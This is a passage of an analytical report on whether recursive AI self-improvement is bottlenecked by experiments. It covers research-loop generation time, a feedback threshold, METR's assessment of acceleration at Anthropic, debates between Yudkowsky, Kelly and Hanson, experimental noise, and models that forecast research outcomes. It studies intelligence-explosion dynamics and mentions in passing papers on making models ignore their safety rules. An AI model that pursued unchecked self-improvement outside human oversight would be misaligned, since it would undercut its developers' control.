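An AI system can't use an improvement to do further research until somebody has built the improved system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of each cycle of research and building the "generation time", and argues that most economic models leave it out. In those models' equations, every gain feeds back into research instantly.

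Suppose each round of self-improvement needs a one-month training run and makes the AI system 30 per cent better by some measure. After 12 rounds, the system is about 23 times (1.3¹²) as good as at the start. This exponential growth is very fast, but its rate stays at 30 per cent a month.

The length of the round has an enormous effect on the result:

| Length of a round | Rounds in a year | Improvement in a year |
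|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 2.9 times |
| One month | 12 | 23 times |
| Half a month | 24 | 540 times |

If each round took half as long and still produced a 30 per cent improvement, there would be twice as many rounds in a year, and the factor by which the system improves in a year would be squared. But a shorter training run may well produce a smaller improvement.

Growth can also accelerate while the rounds stay the same length, if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. But capability still can't become infinite by a particular date, as it does in some models of an intelligence explosion, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

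Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Halving their length each time is enough, as in the old calculation that Chalmers quotes. But rounds of one month, then half a month, then a third, then a quarter, and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

Forethought points out that the loops in AI development differ greatly in length. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to design. Developing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, whereas an agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains are likely to run out while the rest stays the same. AIDE², for example, took about two hours per rewrite but kept only seven of 99.

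Several things could shorten the longer loops:

- More efficient training. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 can halve the length of a run, though companies have often used such gains to train better models instead.
- More chips for each run. Twice as many chips can nearly halve the training time until they spend too long exchanging data, but other experiments then have to wait.
- Improving an existing model with reinforcement learning, which avoids repeating the initial training.
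- Faster work between runs. AI systems could write the code, find the bugs and analyse the results in much less time than people need.

AI will probably speed up the human part of experiments first, since AI agents already do much of this work. This helps most when the human work takes longer than the computation. If each round takes a month of human work followed by a month of training, making the human work instantaneous would only halve the length of the round.

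Forethought suggests that an explosion might therefore go through phases. Growth accelerates while AI systems take over the human part of each round. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a steady but much faster exponential, then slows as capability approaches some limit. The middle phase could be very disruptive even without further acceleration. If AI just made all research ten times as fast, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

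### The threshold for self-sustaining feedback

The length of a round determines how quickly feedback builds up, but not whether it builds up at all. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the condition for this with a reproduction number, similar to the number of people whom each carrier of a disease infects:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share that survives) ÷ increase in difficulty

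Suppose that a small improvement in an AI system could raise research productivity by 10 per cent, but half of this is lost because the company can't test, review and adopt all the new ideas. That leaves 5 per cent. Suppose the improvement also uses up some easy discoveries, making further progress 4 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, so each extra gain leads to a larger one. If progress became 8 per cent harder instead, the number would be about 0.6 and the effect would die away.

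A shortage of experiments can lower the reproduction number by reducing the share of ideas that survive. Slow experiments also slow the feedback by making each cycle longer. With a reproduction number of 1.25, an extra gain can grow by at most a quarter per cycle, however much research the company does. Over a year, it could grow to at most 1.6 times its original size with six-month cycles, or about 15 times with monthly cycles.

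Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold from economic elasticities. This agreement between two different approaches makes the logic more credible. But researchers can't tell whether AI research is above or below the threshold today until they measure the feedback and the rising difficulty over several generations of models. Burtsev chose the values in his own scenarios to illustrate the model.

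The speed of progress can't replace these measurements. A company that doubles its staff and chips may progress much faster even with a reproduction number well below 1, while a company that passes 1 may see almost no change at first. The industry as a whole may also be above 1 even if every company is below it. For example, if each gain at either of two rival companies leads to an average of 0.7 further gains there and 0.4 at the other, the combined number is 1.1.

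Passing the threshold also doesn't have to lead to an endless explosion. As a line of research runs out of good ideas, further progress gets harder, and the reproduction number falls back below 1 unless somebody finds a new approach.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether research is speeding up comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the findings of researchers who spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

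Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR at length. METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks most of the present acceleration is due to AI, mainly through assisting people rather than working alone.

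METR's researchers, as quoted by Zvi, saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, which supports those who expect fast self-improvement. But the researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information, and they are not confident in this assessment.

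Outsiders can't check much of this work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Zvi reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted parts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

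The doubling is also sensitive to the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. According to Zvi, a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos could explain the data from Anthropic's released models. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models that only METR and Anthropic have been able to examine.

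Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration seen on benchmarks might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Forethought explains that if a chess program's rating rises by the same number of points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. An index can therefore rise twice as fast without researchers making discoveries twice as fast.

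Anthropic's staff report much larger benefits than the benchmarks show. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites informal polls and interviews in which users of the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If cognitive labour had really increased 12-fold while experiment compute stayed the same, the CES formula with ρ = −0.2 would predict a tripling in pace. A doubling would fit a ρ of about −0.8, which implies that adding labour alone could never raise the pace more than 2.4-fold.

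That ceiling is too unreliable to take seriously. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and finishing their own tasks faster is not the same as doing 12 people's research. The 12-fold figure also describes a recent model, while the benchmark trend covers a whole year. Experiment compute is also unlikely to have stayed the same.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the compute that goes into experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

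pace of research = constant × labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, the pace doubles, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance explains about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If that 80 per cent came from labour and compute growing together, AI labour alone would account for 0.55 × 80, or 44 per cent, of the acceleration. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says that this doesn't depend on the particular equation.

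On this account, Anthropic may have seen no shortage of experiments partly because it kept adding compute for them. METR's figures would then measure how much AI speeds up research when a company can expand both compute and cognitive labour, not when cognitive labour grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays fixed.

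## Would a much more intelligent system need fewer experiments?

If cognitive labour grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, research can speed up a lot only if the extra thinking gets more out of each experiment or makes some experiments unnecessary. Premise 3 of the argument from testing implies that these gains are limited, because tests take compute and time however intelligent the system is. This debate began long before there were AI research agents that could be used to test it.

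### Einstein and the falling apple

Yudkowsky made the best-known case against this premise in two essays from May 2008. *Einstein's Speed* describes how Albert Einstein found general relativity, his theory of gravity, with hardly any new measurements. Einstein thought someone in a closed room should not be able to tell whether the room is accelerating or the rest of the universe is. He looked for the simplest law of gravity that fitted this idea and the other known laws of physics. In Yudkowsky's view, Einstein still relied on data but made better use of what everyone already had. Less able physicists might have needed decades of extra measurements to reach the same equations.

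*That Alien Message* takes this further with a story in which a human race with an average IQ of 140 receives pictures from another universe, one every ten years, and works out most of that universe's physics from the first three. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near the limit of what can be learned from data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

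A story can't show that this is possible, and Einstein's route to his theory was less direct than the first essay suggests. A commenter pointed out that Einstein, the most famous example of armchair reasoning, followed a wrong path from 1913 to 1915. He needed an observation to correct it, and gave it up partly because his equations predicted only half of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky had already warned that we remember the thinkers who guessed right, and he advised against relying on such reasoning unless experiments are very costly or dangerous.

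*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply by a computational physicist to the claim about the apple, mainly objects that the video doesn't contain the necessary information. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next 2,000 add almost nothing. A webcam also can't show that apples attract each other, because two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he had to build special equipment and shield it from the wind. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

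One commenter answered that a superintelligence might find Einstein's law about as simple as Newton's and consider both until some observation distinguished between them. This is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, since he claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering Einstein's law. But an AI developer with two plausible designs still has to find out which is better.

### Thinkism

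In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". He says nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything published about them, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly accepts that AI could make science much faster, but he doesn't think it could make science instant.

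Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, took a similar position in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, an interview on the forum LessWrong. He put the chance that a human-level AI would become superhuman within days at essentially zero. For five years he put it at 1 per cent, since that at least allows "some experimentation". He doubted that intelligence can be "turbocharged by introspection", because intelligence involves trying things in the world to see what works. He thought an approximation of the world is excellent for proposing solutions but not good enough for evaluating them.

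Protein folding is a useful test of these views. As an example of thinkism, Kelly quotes a scenario in which an AI solves the folding problem for artificial proteins in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It spared biologists many experiments, but it was trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

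Kelly's biological examples apply poorly to AI research. Developers can speed up a training run, whereas no one can make a cell age a thousand times faster. AI companies also have records of thousands of past runs, and a better reasoner might learn things from them that people have missed. The point about redundant frames still applies, though. The 2,000th run of a familiar design at a familiar size adds little to what the others showed, and may not help at all with a new design or a much larger model.

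### Many small innovations

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue over a different reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Hanson holds that most progress, in AI as in the rest of the economy, comes from many small innovations. If he is right, a very intelligent system would have no deep secret of intelligence to discover, and would have to find and check thousands of modest improvements.

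Yudkowsky replied with the example of human evolution. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, and the two species separated only a few million years ago, which is a short time for evolution. Yet humans can do far more than chimpanzees, so a fairly small number of changes can matter a great deal. He also argued that past economic growth is a poor guide because an AI that improves itself can use each gain to find the next one.

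The record of AI research doesn't clearly favour either of them. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, with Legg and Hutter among the co-authors) attributes the past decade's efficiency gains mostly to many incremental changes. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues instead attributes most of the gains to two changes, although it leaves out improvements in data.

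The size of the typical improvement also affects how many experiments a developer needs. A change that cuts training compute tenfold is obvious after one run, but distinguishing a 3 per cent gain from luck takes careful measurement.

### How many tests can a good guess save?

Yudkowsky accepts one firm limit on learning from data, which is that a yes-or-no answer can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a developer has 1,000 designs, each equally likely to be the best. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so ten tests are enough if each one splits the remaining designs roughly in half. No level of intelligence can guarantee success with fewer.

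A designer who starts with better knowledge can usually finish sooner. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the best design is on a shortlist of eight. She uses one test to check whether it is. If so, three more tests will find it, and if not, she needs about ten more. The average is

1 + (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = 4.7 tests

More informative tests also reduce the number needed. A test that can reliably give any of eight results provides as much information as three yes-or-no tests, so four such tests are enough to pick out one of 1,000 designs. Researchers can likewise learn more from a training run by studying how the loss fell, or what happened inside the network, as well as the final score.

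Tests that eliminate half of the designs are hard to find. An ordinary experiment compares two designs and eliminates one, so finding the best of 1,000 takes 999 comparisons. If the designs are combinations of ten optional features, and each feature helps or hurts regardless of the others, ten tests are enough, one for each feature. The developer will need more if the features interact, as they often do in neural networks.

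Greater intelligence could make many of these experiments unnecessary. A researcher who understands how the designs are related can choose an experiment whose result applies to hundreds of them, and avoid most of the 999 comparisons. μP gives developers some of this understanding, because it lets them use a learning rate found at one width for many other widths.

### The cost of noise

The count of ten assumes that every test gives the right answer. In practice, two training runs with the same design end with slightly different losses, because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.002, and a developer wants to detect a difference of 0.001 between two designs. By the usual standards, the test should report a difference that isn't there only 5 per cent of the time, and detect a real one 80 per cent of the time. The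 number of runs is then

runs per design = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 ÷ 0.001)² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. The developer needs 126 runs to compare two designs, and four times as many to detect a difference half as large.

By Hoffmann's formula, a difference of 0.001 is equivalent to almost 3 per cent of the training compute for a model like Chinchilla, and 50 such improvements would cut the compute nearly fourfold. Confirming all 50 would take over 3,200 runs, even if every idea worked and the developer reused the runs from each improvement as the baseline for the next test. If Hanson is right about small innovations, overcoming noise could take more resources than searching for ideas.

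Developers can reduce this cost in several ways:

- Paired runs. The developer gives both designs the same data in the same order and, where possible, the same starting weights. Luck that affects both runs equally then cancels out. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, about seven pairs are enough instead of 63. A change that alters the whole course of training will weaken the correlation and save less.
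- Better proxies. A proxy is a measurement that stands in for the one the developer really cares about. One with half the noise needs only a quarter as many runs. Small models are also proxies, and 63 runs at a hundredth of full size take less compute than one full run. But if a small model ranks two designs in the wrong order, repeating the test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.
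- Early stopping. Suppose the developer can reject nine out of ten candidates after a tenth of their training. Testing 100 candidates then takes as much compute as 19 full runs. The danger is that she rejects a design that starts slowly and finishes well.

Developers already do this without superhuman intelligence. A more intelligent system would probably choose better proxies and stop runs at better times, but it couldn't remove the remaining noise just by thinking harder about the results.

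A much more intelligent system could replace some runs with good forecasts. If its predictions of the difference in loss between two designs are unbiased and typically wrong by 0.001, each prediction is as informative as eight runs of each design. Such forecasts would save a lot of compute, but predicting the loss that accurately is very hard.

### Can forecasts replace experiments?

*TasteVal* (2026), which describes a test of research judgement, explains that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can use the compute for experiments whose results are uncertain.

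Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. (This is Jiaxin Wen, not the Wen who compared optimizers.) They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to make a model ignore its safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. The predictor had to pick the idea that did better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

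The model compared each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the right idea both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent if each guess were independent, and 50 per cent if the guesser always picked the same idea in both orders. GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent before the extra training and 77 per cent after it.

The comparison with people was much smaller, covering 45 pairs about language models. Five experienced researchers judged each pair for about nine minutes. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, and the AI system was right for 29. Choosing the best person on each topic after seeing the results raises the human score to 27. With only 45 pairs, even the gap of seven could be luck. People might also do better on a problem they have worked on for months than on one they have considered for nine minutes.

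Published papers are an unusual sample too, because researchers mostly publish ideas that worked. A predictor could score well by recognising which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, which is some evidence against this, but they couldn't rule out shortcuts of this kind. They also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. It was right for 21 of them, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

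*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a much smaller model trained on results from public leaderboards. It scored 77 per cent on new pairs under the same strict scoring, against 61 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. But on recent work outside language research, such as speech synthesis, the paper's best version scored only 49 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46. On Wen's test pairs, the best version scored 67 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for Wen's own trained system.

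The forecasts were also less reliable when the two ideas had performed similarly. The version that scored 77 per cent overall got 71 per cent of the closest pairs right, compared with about 85 per cent of the others. Small differences also take the most experimental runs to detect, so forecasts help least with the comparisons that need the most compute.

A forecaster this good could still save many experiments. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 ideas would work, and that the forecaster classifies each idea correctly 77 per cent of the time. It would keep 77 of the good ideas and 207 of the bad ones. Testing those 284 would take 3.7 experiments per success instead of ten, but 23 good ideas would be lost. With an accuracy of 64 per cent, it would take about six experiments per success.

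The best current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and may be better forecasters. Companies don't yet seem to trust the models' judgement very much. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment in which METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies was relying on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### Which experiments would remain?

Better reasoning makes an experiment unnecessary when the result follows from what people already know. Many experiments today are probably of this kind. Researchers repeat earlier work, start runs that fail because of a bug, and tune settings that a rule like μP could have supplied. They also test ideas that a better-informed colleague would have rejected. A much more intelligent system could avoid most of these runs and, judging by today's forecasting models, wouldn't need a complete theory to do so.

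A much more intelligent system would still need experiments to choose between designs that are almost equally good, unless its forecasts were more precise than the noise in experimental results. It would also need them when a design or model size is so new that past results are a poor guide. And it couldn't skip the final training run, even if it knew exactly how the model would turn out.

These remaining experiments are also likely to need more compute over time. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that continues, a test that uses 1 per cent of the largest run's compute will need 64 times as much compute in three years as it does now. AI researchers that think a thousand times as fast as people would still have to wait for it to finish. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow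 self-improvement long before it becomes infinitely fast, but say it is unknown when.

Fast-thinking researchers would have a strong incentive to rely on smaller tests, and might be much better than people at extrapolating from them. But Kaplan's curves looked reliable until other researchers trained larger models. Even researchers who reason very well would occasionally have to run a large experiment to check whether small ones still predict results at larger scales.
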